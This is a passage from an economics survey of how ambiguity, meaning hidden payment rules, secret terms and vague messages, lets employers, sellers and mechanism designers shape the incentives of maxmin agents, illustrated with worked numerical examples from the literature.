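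Dütting and colleagues also construct cases that come as close as you like to this limit, but the contracts are extreme. In one such case, with four actions, success is worth 10,000 to the employer and the intended action costs the agent about 9,997. An ordinary contract earns her at most 1, and the ambiguous one earns 2.97. One of its two rules pays about 10,000 for success. The other pays about 10 billion for a failure that happens one time in a million if the agent does the work, and every time if he does nothing. A maxmin agent ignores the possible 10 billion. An agent who gave that rule any weight would prefer to do nothing, and higher pay would not change his mind unless the weight was below one in a million. The ratio of *n* − 1 is therefore a limit for pure maxmin agents facing an employer with unlimited funds, and we can infer little from it about agents who are only somewhat averse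 to ambiguity.

If some outcomes are worth less than zero, the ratio has no upper limit. In one example, the intended action costs the worker 20 and earns the employer 200 with probability 0.6. Otherwise, one of two equally likely kinds of accident loses her 200. An ordinary contract must pay 60 on average for work worth 40, so the employer does without the work and earns nothing. An ambiguous contract that pays 100 for one kind of accident, without specifying which, costs her 20 on average and leaves a profit of 20.

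### When both sides gain

An ambiguous contract can also make an agent better off, by making a larger job profitable for the employer. In the fifth example of Dütting and colleagues, there are two kinds of success, each worth 9. The thorough action costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, with both kinds equally likely. Each of two shortcuts costs 0.6 and succeeds 40% of the time, mostly with one kind of success.

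| Contract | Induced action | Employer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for the first kind of success | Shortcut | 3 | 0 |
| 6 for either kind | Thorough | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 8 for one kind, not specified which | Thorough | 4 | 0.2 |

With ordinary contracts, the employer prefers the shortcut because the thorough job would cost her 4.8 in expected pay. Ambiguity lowers that to 3.2, so she chooses the thorough job and the agent earns 0.2 instead of 0. He would earn 1.8 if she used an ordinary contract for the same work.

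### Pay schemes that leave no room for ambiguity

Dütting and colleagues call a class of payment rules ambiguity-proof if an employer limited to that class can never induce an action more cheaply with an ambiguous contract than with an ordinary one. They prove that a class is ambiguity-proof exactly when it is ordered, meaning that of any two rules in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. In an ordered class, the lowest-paying rule in any announced set is the worst for the agent whichever action the agent takes. The agent therefore behaves as if that rule were the whole contract, and the employer cannot use different rules to deter different shortcuts.

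Linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of output, pass this test when output is never negative. An agent who doesn't know whether his commission is 10% or 20% plans for 10%. Affine contracts, which add base pay to a commission, fail as a class because two of them can cross. For example, a salary of 1 pays more than a 20% commission when output is 0 and less when output is 10. A set of affine contracts passes if they all pay zero at the same level of output and output can't fall below that level.

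Crossing can make an agent willing to take an action that no ordinary contract could induce. Suppose he can produce 0 at no cost, 10 for certain at a cost of 1, or 0 or 10 with equal probability, also at a cost of 1. If the contract leaves open whether it pays the salary or the commission, every action is worth 0 to him in the worst case, so he is willing to take the third. But the employer would hardly want him to, since he could produce 10 for certain at the same cost.

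Ambiguity between affine contracts never raises the employer's best profit, though it can make a particular action cheaper to induce. Expected pay under an affine contract depends only on expected output. Suppose the lowest possible output is 0. To deter the less productive actions, at least one of the contracts must include a high enough commission, and the intended action then costs the employer at least that share of its expected output. If she offered the same commission unambiguously and with no base pay, the agent would choose the intended action or a more productive one, and she would keep at least as much. Step bonuses, however, can cross in a way that does raise profit, as in the example with bonuses of 11 and 22.

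### Ambiguity about what the work will produce

So far, the ambiguity has been about the payment rule, and the employer has designed the rule so that the ambiguity doesn't affect expected pay for the intended action. If the odds of the outcomes are ambiguous instead, expected pay for the intended action becomes ambiguous too, and the employer can end up worse off.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a team whose members know how their efforts affect average output but not how output varies around that average. Output is zero if any member does nothing, and even full effort leaves average output below the maximum. Zuo looks for effort levels that form an equilibrium under every distribution consistent with those averages, meaning that no member wants to change effort alone. If any member's contract is not affine, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to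 do nothing.

This is because non-affine pay depends on how output varies. Suppose a member gets a bonus of 1 when output reaches 10, and average output is 5. The member never gets the bonus if output is always 5, but gets it half the time if output is 0 or 10 with equal probability. When the distribution can vary this much, there is always one under which working slightly less leaves expected pay unchanged, so the member would rather work less. The argument applies at every positive level of effort, but not at zero effort, where output is certain to be zero.

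The theorem requires the equilibrium to hold under every distribution, so its result is narrower than Zuo's interpretation that ambiguity drives ambiguity-averse agents to zero effort. An agent who maximizes worst-case pay may still work. For instance, if pay rises with the square of output, the worst case is output that doesn't vary, and extra effort still raises pay in that case.

In Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, the agent has imprecise beliefs about output and chooses as in Bewley's model. An earlier version of their model, Rigotti (2001), *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, shows how much depends on Bewley's inertia assumption. Without it, the agent must prefer the intended action to every other action under all his beliefs. This is impossible if his beliefs about the intended action overlap with his beliefs about one that takes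 less effort. With inertia, he only needs to prefer the intended action to staying out under all his beliefs, as long as he does not also prefer an alternative to staying out under all of them.

In one example, high effort costs the agent 2, low effort costs 1 and staying out is worth 0. The agent thinks that high effort succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and low effort with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6. Because these ranges overlap, no contract can induce high effort without inertia. With inertia, base pay of 0.75 and a bonus of 2.5 for success can induce it. High effort is then worth at least 0 under every belief. Low effort could be worth as much as 1.25, but its lowest value is also 0, so the agent can't be sure that it beats staying out. If the employer thinks high effort succeeds with probability 0.7, she expects to pay 2.5. She could pay just 2 if the agent had precise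 beliefs that matched hers and low effort made success less likely. The agent's imprecise beliefs therefore cost her 0.5, unlike the salesperson's fear of the worst rule, which saved the employer money.

Lopomo and colleagues give conditions under which the unique best contract for such an agent has only two pay levels, flat pay and a bonus. Each additional pay level adds a probability about which the agent may be more pessimistic than the employer, and she has to compensate him for that pessimism. Rigotti shows that merging pay levels saves her money until only the variation needed to motivate the agent remains. Dumav and Khan find conditions under which contracts of this form are enough to induce an action under three models of ambiguity attitude. An employer can still exploit a maxmin agent with contracts this simple by leaving the bonus threshold vague. Two flat-pay-plus-bonus contracts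 with different thresholds can cross, so she can use one to deter actions that take less effort and the other to deter those that take more.

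## How much can a seller extract from a buyer who fears the worst?

A seller cannot see how much a buyer is willing to pay, just as an employer cannot see the effort she pays for. The seller therefore normally has to give some buyers a better deal than they would have settled for, and ambiguity can help her take back that surplus.

### The rent that buyers normally keep

Suppose a buyer values a good at $20 with probability 0.3, at $30 with probability 0.2 and at $40 with probability 0.5, and only he knows which. A seller who could see his value would charge that amount and earn $32 on average. If she asks him his value and charges what he reports, he will say $20. Her best ordinary scheme is a fixed price of $30, which he accepts with probability 0.7, so she earns $21 on average. A fixed price of $20 or $40 would earn her $20 on average.

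At a price of $30, a buyer who values the good at $40 keeps a surplus of $10, called his information rent. This rent averages $5 over all buyers, and another $6 of surplus is lost because buyers who value the good at $20 don't buy it. The seller cannot serve the $20 buyers and also charge the others more, since a $40 buyer can pretend to be a $20 buyer and take any deal that a $20 buyer would accept.

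### Hiding which terms apply

di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, let the seller commit to a selling rule and conceal from a maxmin buyer which of several rules it is. The ambiguity is entirely her creation, as it was in the ambiguous contract. With the same three kinds of buyer, she could announce two rules:

| Value the buyer reports | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
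| $20 | No sale | Sale at $20 |
| $30 | Sale at $30 | No sale |
| $40 | Sale at $40 | Sale at $40 |

An honest buyer gains nothing under either rule. A $40 buyer who reports $20 gains $20 under Rule B but nothing under Rule A. If he reports $30, he gains $10 under Rule A but nothing under Rule B. Any understatement therefore gains him $0 in the worst case, the same as honesty, and these models assume that an indifferent buyer reports honestly. The seller earns $26 under both rules, so the buyer can't infer the rule from her interests. She earns $5 more than she would with the fixed price of $30, and this gain equals the entire average rent.

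This would not work with only two kinds of buyer, say those who value the good at $20 and at $40. Let *q* be the lowest probability, across the rules, with which a $20 buyer gets the good. He must not lose money under any rule, so a $40 buyer who imitates him is sure to gain at least $20 · *q*, and the seller must leave an honest $40 buyer at least that much. An ordinary scheme that sells to the $20 buyer with probability *q* need not leave the $40 buyer any more than this, so it can earn her as much as the rule with that probability. Since her rules must all earn the same to be credible, none of them can beat the best ordinary scheme.

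A third type of buyer changes this because the seller can spoil the $20 report under one rule and the $30 report under another. Each rule gives up sales to only one type. She never needs to spoil the highest report, since nobody gains by overstating his value. In an earlier version of the article, Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012) prove that with *N* types of buyer, the smallest optimal scheme contains *N* − 1 rules, so with two types it is an ordinary scheme with a single rule.

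They also show that the seller's share of the surplus grows as types become more numerous and each becomes less likely. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, so the average surplus is $50.50. The best fixed price earns $25.50. With 99 rules, each refusing to sell at a different report from $1 to $99, the seller gives up at most $0.99 in sales on average. She can make every rule earn $49.51 by sometimes withholding the good from $100 buyers under the more profitable rules. If values form a continuum, each rule needs to refuse only a single value, which has probability zero, and the seller takes all the surplus.

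Posting 99 rules would be impractical, but di Tillio and colleagues also describe ambiguous schemes that are easy to implement and still beat the best unambiguous one. The buyer's attitude is a more serious restriction, as it was for the salesperson with the ambiguous contract. A $40 buyer would lie if he were a Bayesian, or if he could draw lots between reporting $20 and $30. If he put a weight of even one tenth on the best case, reporting $20 would be worth $2 to him, so the seller would have to leave him some rent.

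### Selling insurance against unknown rivals

The seller doesn't need hidden terms if buyers are already unsure about something that matters to the sale. In an auction, for example, bidders may not know how much their rivals are likely to value the good. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006), in *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, study two maxmin bidders whose set of priors about each other's value includes every prior that the seller considers possible. They prove that a full-insurance auction, in which a bidder's payoff depends on his own value but not on whether he wins, is then always among the seller's best auctions.

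The seller can profit by insuring the bidder against losing. Suppose he gains $10 if he wins an auction and nothing if he loses. The seller believes he wins half the time. He thinks the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 and assumes the worst, so the auction is worth $4 to him. She can charge him $6 more if he wins and pay him $4 if he loses. He then gets $4 either way and considers himself no worse off, while she expects to collect an extra ½ · 6 − ½ · 4 = $1.

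This change must not tempt other bidders to copy his bid. If the chance of winning with that bid is *p*, the new terms cost a copier 10*p* − 4 on average, which is never negative when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so copying is no more attractive than before. In the general proof, the extra payments likewise average zero under the bidder's own worst-case prior and at least zero under every other prior in his set, including the seller's.

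If the seller has a single prior and the bidders' set of priors contains every prior close enough to it, only auctions that fully insure the bidders are optimal. Bose and colleagues show that first-price and second-price auctions are generally not optimal. They also find that if the seller is averse to ambiguity and the bidders are not, an auction that fully insures the seller is one of the optimal auctions.

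Full insurance still leaves bidders a rent, because a bidder with a high value can always imitate one with a slightly lower value. Suppose the bidders' set of priors is an epsilon-contamination of the seller's prior *F*, with a share ε of worst-case thinking over all distributions. In the worst case, a bidder who copies someone with value *y* wins with probability (1 − ε)*F*(*y*), and the rent grows at that rate as his value rises. If *v*\* is the lowest value that the seller serves, a bidder with value *v* keeps

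$$(1-\varepsilon)\int_{v^*}^{v}F(y)\,dy$$

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting ε = 0.2 lowers the rent of a bidder with value 1 from 0.375 to 0.32 and raises the seller's revenue from 0.417 to 0.453. She also lowers her reserve from 0.50 to 0.44, because selling to weaker bidders now adds less to the rents she must leave stronger ones. Bidders with values between 0.44 and about 0.68 earn slightly more rent than Bayesian bidders would, and only those with higher values earn less.

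Real auctions rarely pay the losers. Bose and colleagues mention the Amsterdam auction, which gives a losing bidder a premium, as a partial exception, and they find the general absence of full insurance puzzling. Baik and Hwang (2021), in *Auction design with ambiguity*, offer an explanation for the case where bidders' priors all lie within some distance of the seller's. They prove that the first-price auction is optimal among auctions that give the good to the highest-value bidder and pay losers nothing. A bidder in a first-price auction knows what he will pay if he wins, but in a second-price auction the price depends on his rival's bid. Replacing that uncertain price with its average leaves the winner's worst case at least as good, and the seller can charge him for any improvement. If she can pay losers a limited premium, she fully insures the low-value bidders and partly insures the rest.

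Another advantage of a first-price auction is that the seller can run it without knowing the bidders' sets of priors, which she would need to set the right insurance payments. Hwang and Baik returned to the subject with Youngwoo Koh in a 2026 article subtitled *Optimality of the first-price auction*.

### A price that falls in secret

All these schemes settle the sale in one step. Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, keep the epsilon-contaminated beliefs about rivals but spread the sale over many rounds. The seller announces a list of falling prices. In each round she picks one of two buyers at random and secretly offers him the good at the current price. If he refuses, she makes the same offer to the other buyer, and if both refuse she moves to the next price. A buyer who gets an offer doesn't know whether his rival has already turned it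 down.

Suppose a buyer with value *v* can buy now at price *p*, and the next price is lower by Δ. Buying gives him *v* − *p* for sure. If he waits, he puts weight ε on a distribution under which his rival is certain to take the good first, so waiting is worth at most (1 − ε)(*v* − *p* + Δ). He therefore buys now whenever

$$\Delta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}(v-p)$$

If the buyer's value is 0.80, the price is 0.78 and ε = 0.05, buying now gives him 0.02 and the right-hand side is about 0.00105. If the next price is 0.779, waiting gives him at most 0.95 · 0.021 = 0.01995, which is less than 0.02, so he buys now.

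A Bayesian with the same value would wait, because a small price cut also brings only a small risk of losing the good. Suppose his rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival buys in the previous, current and next rounds if it is at least 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 respectively. The buyer may be the first or the second to receive an offer in each round. Taking both possibilities into account, the probability that he gets the good next round if he refuses now is

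$$H=\frac{0.800+0.799}{0.800+0.801}\approx0.9988$$

Waiting is then worth 0.021 · 0.9988 ≈ 0.02097, more than the 0.02 from buying. As the seller makes the cuts smaller, the Bayesian's risk shrinks along with the saving, but the risk the maxmin buyer fears never falls below ε.

Experience during the sale doesn't reassure the buyer either. If the price has fallen for a hundred rounds and the good is still unsold, his rival cannot have a very high value, but may still be about to buy. In Bose and Daripa's model, the buyer applies the weight ε afresh in every round. If he instead forms his set of priors once and updates it, the weight on the feared distribution can even rise, because nobody bought in earlier rounds, as that distribution implied.

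By choosing small enough cuts, the seller can sell to almost every buyer at almost his full value, however small ε is, provided it is positive. The best one-step auction behaves differently, since its rents approach the Bayesian ones as ε falls to zero. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.2, the outcomes compare as follows:

| Selling method | Seller's revenue | Kept by a buyer with value 1 |
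|---|---|---|
| Best auction for Bayesian buyers | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Best one-step auction for maxmin buyers | 0.453 | 0.32 |
| Secret falling price, in the limit of tiny cuts | 0.667 | 0 |

The extra power of the falling price comes from dynamic inconsistency, with the arrival of an offer as the news that reverses the buyer's plan. In Bose and Daripa's example, a buyer might get an offer that would leave him a gain of 10. If he declines, he might get a second offer that would leave him 15. He considers two priors:

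| | No first offer | First offer only | Both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Prior 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before the first offer arrives, he plans to hold out for the second. He prefers this plan because it is worth 0.10 · 15 = 1.5 under both priors, while planning to accept the first offer is worth only 1.1 under Prior 1. Once the first offer arrives, he accepts it, because 10 for certain is better than holding out, which is worth only 0.10/0.20 · 15 = 7.5 under Prior 2.

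Buyers in the falling-price sale foresee this behaviour but cannot prevent it. Bose and Daripa note that if buyers could commit to a plan beforehand, they would keep at least as much as in the best one-step auction, which is about 0.18 for a buyer with value 0.80 when ε = 0.2. A seller who follows the recipe with a maximum rent of 0.05 leaves that buyer at most 0.05. Bade shows that the standard revelation principle holds in full for dynamically consistent ambiguity-averse agents. For such buyers, a one-step scheme in which everyone reports truthfully can reproduce the outcome of any procedure, so the seller would gain nothing from spreading the sale over many rounds.

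### How fragile is the falling-price result?

The buyer's fear stays above ε only because he can imagine that nearly all the probability sits on the narrow band of rival values that would trigger a purchase now. Bose and Daripa show that it is enough for him to consider the distributions under which a rival's value is below *x* with probability *xⁿ*, for every whole number *n*, because a large *n* concentrates the probability near the top of whatever range is left. A finite set of such distributions is not enough. If *n* could not exceed 10, the chance of losing the good in the example would be about 1.2% under the feared distribution instead of 100%. With a weight of 0.05 on that distribution, waiting would be worth about 0.02096, and the buyer would wait just as the Bayesian does.

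Making the offers secretly and one at a time also matters. If the seller offered each price to both buyers at once and drew lots when both accepted, a buyer who accepted could no longer be sure of getting the good. Accepting and rejecting would then both be ambiguous, and Bose and Daripa find that the seller could no longer take the full surplus. Bayesian buyers would behave almost identically under the two formats.

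The number of rounds is another practical limit. To hold every buyer's rent to at most 0.05 when ε = 0.2, the seller in Bose and Daripa's model starts at a price of 0.95 and lowers it by about half a percent per round. She needs about 430 prices to get down to 0.10, and more than 1,700 if ε = 0.05. The model assumes that neither side loses anything by going through these rounds. The theorem holds for any positive ε, but a nearly Bayesian buyer is a poor target unless the seller can easily make thousands of offers.

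### Promises, menus and experience

All of these schemes require the seller to keep promises she would later like to break. Once a buyer has reported $20, a seller with Rules A and B would rather apply Rule B and make a sale. A $40 buyer who expected her to do this would report $20 and keep $20. In a full-insurance auction, she has to pay bidders who have already lost. With a falling price, she must stick to small cuts. If the buyer with value 0.80 expected the price to drop from 0.78 to 0.77, waiting could be worth up to 0.95 · 0.03 = 0.0285, more than the 0.02 he would gain by buying now, so he would refuse to buy at 0.78.

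Vague terms can hurt or help the seller, depending on the mechanism. A buyer facing Rules A and B takes part because he knows he will not pay more than the value he reports under either rule. If he knew only that some of the terms were secret, he could not rule out paying for nothing, and a maxmin buyer would stay away. In the falling-price sale, vagueness about the procedure can help the seller because, as Bose and Daripa point out, it makes waiting look worse without affecting the sure gain from buying now. Buyers' doubts about the good itself, however, can force the seller to lower her price.

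Repeated sales threaten hidden terms most directly. If buyers saw from past sales that Rules A and B each applied half the time, a $40 buyer would value a report of $20 at $10. Even if buyers didn't know the exact frequency, an auditor who certified that each rule applied at least a quarter of the time would make that report worth at least $5. In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) studies ambiguous payment rules among several parties and therefore regards one-off or changing settings as the natural applications. Odahara adds that enforceable contracts tied to the rule that applies could also remove the ambiguity. For example, an insurer who considered Rules A and B equally likely could offer a $40 buyer almost $10 for certain in exchange for whatever the buyer gained by reporting $20.

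Bidders who are unsure about their rivals can learn from published bids. If such records lowered ε from 0.2 to 0.05, revenue in the best one-step auction would fall from 0.453 to 0.425, most of the way back to the Bayesian 0.417. A seller who profits from this ambiguity therefore has a reason to keep past bids secret. In the falling-price sale, the same records could hurt the seller more by ruling out the extreme distributions on which the result depends. Seeing only that earlier goods sold would help buyers less, because a buyer who fears losing to a rival already expects goods to sell at high prices.

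## Can ambiguity make several parties report truthfully?

Many group decisions depend on what each person privately knows, and people may lie about it even when they would all do better if everyone were honest. A designer can also use ambiguity to remove the temptation to lie, without trying to take anyone's money. Whether the participants benefit depends on what the designer does with their answers.

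### A message that makes lying look risky

The example from Bose and Renou mentioned earlier has two players, each of whom privately knows which of two types he is. Call the types flexible and firm. The designer asks both players for their types and picks the outcome that is efficient if they answer truthfully. A firm player gets 2 if he admits it and 0 if he claims to be flexible, so he is honest. A flexible player may prefer to lie:

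| Flexible player's report | Payoff if the other reports "flexible" | Payoff if the other reports "firm" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flexible" (truth) | 2 | 1 |
| "Firm" (lie) | 3 | 0 |

Each player thinks the other is flexible with probability 2/3. If the other player is honest, a flexible player expects 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3 from telling the truth and 2/3 · 3 = 2 from lying, and therefore lies. Two flexible players are in effect playing chicken, since each wants to claim to be firm as long as the other doesn't.

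Suppose the designer adds a round of communication. Each player privately reports his type to a mediator, who sends him message A or B about the other player's report. Under one rule, A means "flexible" and B means "firm", and under the other the meanings are swapped. The players don't know which rule applies. They then report their types again, and only these second reports affect the outcome.

The messages work like the politician's revealing test. After either message, a player considers it possible that the other player is certainly flexible and possible that he is certainly firm. Telling the truth now guarantees him 1, while lying guarantees him 0, so a maxmin player tells the truth. Randomizing doesn't help, because a player who tells the truth with probability *s* gets only *s* if the other is firm. He also has no reason to lie to the mediator in the first round, since he expects both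 second reports to be honest whatever he says.

Flexible players benefit from this scheme. Without the mediator, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each flexible player lies a quarter of the time and gets 3/2 on average. With the mediator, each flexible player gets 5/3. Firm players get 2 either way.

The scheme also works if the players know only that each rule applies at least a third of the time. This is because a flexible player tells the truth as long as the lowest probability he gives to the other being flexible is at most ½. An alpha-maxmin player is honest if he puts a weight of at least ½ on the worst case. But a Bayesian who considered the two rules equally likely would learn nothing from the message, and would lie.

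### The plan each player abandons

To show what the scheme relies on, Bose and Renou restate the player's problem with an urn of 90 balls. Sixty balls carry the label "flexible" and 30 the label "firm". Each ball also carries a letter. Either all the flexible balls carry A and all the firm ones B, or the reverse. The player sees only the letter on the drawn ball, and then chooses between truth and lying. Before seeing it, he can rank his plans:

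| Plan | Value if A marks flexible | Value if B marks flexible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always tell the truth | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Tell the truth only after A | 4/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| Tell the truth only after B | 7/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

He would plan to lie whichever letter he receives, but once he receives either one, he tells the truth. Bose and Renou acknowledge that their ambiguous messages can achieve something new only if players are dynamically inconsistent in some way like this. By his own earlier calculation, each flexible player loses 1/3 by abandoning his plan. But that calculation assumed that the other player would be honest, and a flexible opponent is honest only because he abandons his plan too.

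### How far the mediator can go

Bose and Renou prove a version of the revelation principle for mechanisms with any number of rounds of ambiguous messages before the final choice. One round of messages followed by one round of direct reports can achieve everything such a mechanism can.

The messages must make honesty optimal under every set of beliefs they can produce, even for a player who has lied to the mediator. The beliefs must also average to the prior, as in persuasion, which limits what the designer can do. In one example, a player tells the truth only if his lowest estimate of the probability that the other player is a certain type is at least ½, but his prior is 1/3. His beliefs must average 1/3, so no messages can keep them all at ½ or above. Bose and Renou show that a mechanism with several stages of final reports works in this case, so their theorem doesn't cover every possible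 mechanism.

Honesty also need not be the only equilibrium. If both players always told the mediator "flexible", the messages would carry no information and the players would be back in the game of chicken. *Full Implementation under Ambiguity* (Guo and Yannelis, 2021) gives conditions under which a mechanism has no bad equilibria when people already have ambiguous beliefs about each other. The mechanism rules them out partly by rewarding someone who reveals that the others are playing a bad equilibrium.

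A seller can use the same mediator for her own profit. Suppose two buyers each value a unit of a good at either 2 or 1, and making *q* units costs *q*²/2. The efficient plan is to make 2 units if either buyer has the high value and 1 unit otherwise, and to divide them equally among the buyers with the highest value. The seller follows this plan and charges each buyer the full value he reports for what he receives. A high-value buyer who reports the low value gains ½ if his rival's value is low, but gets no units if it is high. After an ambiguous message about the rival, lying is therefore worth 0 in the worst case, the same as telling the truth. The seller then takes the whole surplus. The hidden price rules for a single buyer needed at least three types, but two are enough here because the ambiguity is about the rival.

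### Bets with a hidden direction

In *Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Transfers*, Guo (2019) makes only the payments ambiguous. Each report a participant can make comes with a bet on what the others report, and the designer hides which way the bets go.

In one of Guo's examples, with dollar values added here, a buyer values a good at $40, $30 or $20. His rival is one of two types, X or Y, and always values the good less. The buyer's own value tells him something about the rival:

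| Buyer's value | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Bet pays if X | Bet pays if Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1/3 | 2/3 | $60 | −$30 |
| $30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | $30 | −$60 |
| $20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −$60 | $60 |

The buyer gets the good, pays the value he reports and takes the bet attached to that report. One rule uses the bets as shown, and the other reverses every sign. An honest buyer's bet is worth zero on average under both rules. If a $40 buyer reports $30, he saves $10, but the bet for that report is worth −$30 to him under one rule and $30 under the other. If he reports $20, he saves $20 but loses $20 on the bet in the worst case. No buyer gains in the worst case by understating his value, so the seller collects the full value. The rival takes the other side of each bet and cannot gain by lying either.

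A single set of known bets could not do this. The $20 buyer's beliefs are the average of the other two buyers' beliefs, so a bet that is fair to him can't be a losing bet for both of them, and at least one of them would report $20. With two opposite sets of bets, the seller can use each set to deter a different lie, as the employer does with her payment rules.

Guo's condition, "beliefs determine preferences", is that no two types of the same person have the same beliefs about the others. The designer can extract the full surplus whatever the participants' payoffs are if and only if everyone meets this condition. If the $40 and $20 buyers had the same beliefs, they would value every bet equally, and the $40 buyer could copy the $20 buyer and keep $20. The method therefore fails when values are independent, because a buyer then can't infer anything about his rival from his own value.

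The same bets can support an efficient outcome in which people take part voluntarily and their payments sum to zero. If the participants share a common prior, Guo's condition is again necessary and sufficient to guarantee this. With known rules, no condition on beliefs can guarantee it for two participants. The designer can add the bets to any balanced payments that everyone would accept, so the participants can share the gains. If each person's payoff depends only on her own information, the guarantee still holds when one person fails the condition, but Guo's construction then gives her the whole surplus. In an example with one seller and one buyer, the seller fails the condition and the buyer keeps nothing on average.

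The bets may be too large for real participants. An honest $20 buyer in the auction ends up either paying $80 or receiving $40. The stakes must grow as the types' beliefs become more alike, and also if the buyer gives the best case some weight. They double when the weight on the worst case is α = 3/4, and no stakes are large enough when α = 1/2.

### Giving back the money from an auction

Odahara starts from a mechanism that already gives people a reason to report truthfully and uses ambiguity only to return the money it collects. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always optimal. With bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner pays 6. Some operators, such as a clearinghouse owned by its members, may not be allowed to keep this revenue. If the operator split it equally between the two losers, the second-highest bidder could raise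 his bid from 6 to 8 and receive 4 instead of 3.

Odahara's operator announces two payment rules before the bids. An outside process that nobody can manipulate selects one of them afterwards.

| Bidder | Original payment | Rule A | Rule B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bids 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bids 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

Both rules return all the revenue, which the operator was not allowed to keep. For every set of bids, each bidder's worst-case payment equals his payment in the ordinary auction, so a maxmin bidder compares his possible bids exactly as he did before. The bidders gain 6 in total, and none of them pays more under either rule than in the ordinary auction.

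But bidders have less incentive to be honest than in the ordinary auction. If the second bidder raises his bid to 8, he gains nothing under Rule B and 1 under Rule A. A maxmin bidder is indifferent, but a Bayesian who thinks Rule A has any chance of applying would overbid. Insurance against the choice of rule, which can also undo a seller's hidden terms, gives the bidder a reason to overbid too. If an insurer took the second bidder's Rule A refund and paid him half that amount whichever rule applied, he would receive 2 by bidding 8, compared with 1.5 by bidding honestly.

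Learning how often each rule applies forces the operator to use more extreme payments. If bidders' beliefs about these frequencies are epsilon-contaminated, each values his payment at (1 − ε) times its estimated average plus ε times its highest possible level. When we add this up over all bidders, the averages cancel because every rule balances. To preserve the original incentives, the bidders' highest payments must therefore satisfy

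$$\text{sum of highest payments}=\frac{\text{original revenue}}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 1/5, the sum is 30. In Odahara's three-rule version, one rule then charges the winner 14 for an item he values at 9. The repair is impossible if bidders know the frequencies exactly, and the operator must recalculate the payments whenever ε changes. Odahara shows that the repair can still work if bidders give some weight to the best case, but with three bidders the weight on the worst case must exceed 1/3, and the payments grow without limit as that weight falls toward 1/3.

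An operator who may keep some of the money has a safer option in Ruggiero Cavallo's rule, which Odahara compares with the repair. The rule bases each bidder's refund only on the other bids, so nobody can increase his own refund. With these bids, the rule returns 8/3 out of the 6, and it also works for Bayesian bidders.

### Do cautious people trade more efficiently?

People who are already unsure about each other may not need such devices. The standard benchmark is a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for a buyer and a seller with independent private values. If it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part or receives an outside subsidy. Sellers exaggerate their costs and buyers understate their values, so some worthwhile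 trades don't happen.

De Castro and Yannelis (2018), in *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility*, find that this conflict disappears for people who consider every distribution of the others' information possible. They also prove that, within a broad class of preferences, such people's preferences are the only ones under which every efficient allocation is incentive compatible. Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, explains that a buyer and a seller with such beliefs report truthfully because each is certain that they won't trade and so sees nothing to gain from lying. Wolitzky considers such unrestricted beliefs extreme.

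Wolitzky instead assumes that each side knows the other's average value and the range of possible values, but little else. This would be the case if they started with a common prior and didn't know how much the other had since learned. If values and costs lie between 0 and 1, with an average cost of *c*\* and an average value of *v*\*, efficient trade is possible when

$$\frac{c^*}{1-c^*}\ln\frac{1}{c^*}+\frac{1-v^*}{v^*}\ln\frac{1}{1-v^*}\ge 1$$

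Caution helps because a cautious seller who overstates her cost fears losing trades with the best possible buyer. Suppose her cost is 0.2 and she knows that the buyer's average value is 0.5. In her worst case, the buyer's value is either 0.2, which leaves no gain from trade, or 1. Since the average is 0.5, they trade with probability 0.375. If she claims a cost of 0.3, the worst case changes to a value of either 0.3 or 1, and the probability of trade falls to 0.286. A Bayesian seller who considers all values equally likely would expect to lose only trades with buyers whose values are between 0.2 and 0.3, which are worth little.

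Wolitzky's mechanism gives each side just enough of the gains from trade to offset its temptation to lie. The seller with a cost of 0 and the buyer with a value of 1 need the largest shares. If the average cost and average value are both ½, each needs about 31% of the gains, so efficient trade is possible. If the average cost is 0.2 and the average value is 0.8, each needs about 60%. Efficient trade is then impossible because the two shares exceed the total gains. Caution therefore helps least when the average gains from trade are largest, because each side is then less afraid that holding out will lose it the deal.

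If the average value is below the average cost, a reference price between the two is enough. The buyer and seller trade at that price if both accept it. If only one refuses and trade is still worthwhile, they trade at the refuser's value or cost. A seller whose cost is above the reference price has no reason to exaggerate it, because in her worst case the buyer always has the average value, which is below her cost, so they never trade.

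In Wolitzky's model, nobody creates the ambiguity and the traders never have to abandon a plan, but he assumes that they cannot hedge by randomizing. Both sides can share the gains under his double auction. Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, show that slight ambiguity is enough for almost all worthwhile trades to take place, but they rely on dynamic inconsistency. They adapt the secretly falling price by having a third party ask the seller, and then the buyer, to accept each price in turn. The buyer now fears that the seller will refuse, rather than that a rival will buy, and again accepts a price close to his full value, so the seller gets nearly all the gains.

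## Does vague talk work without commitment, and how do people respond to it?

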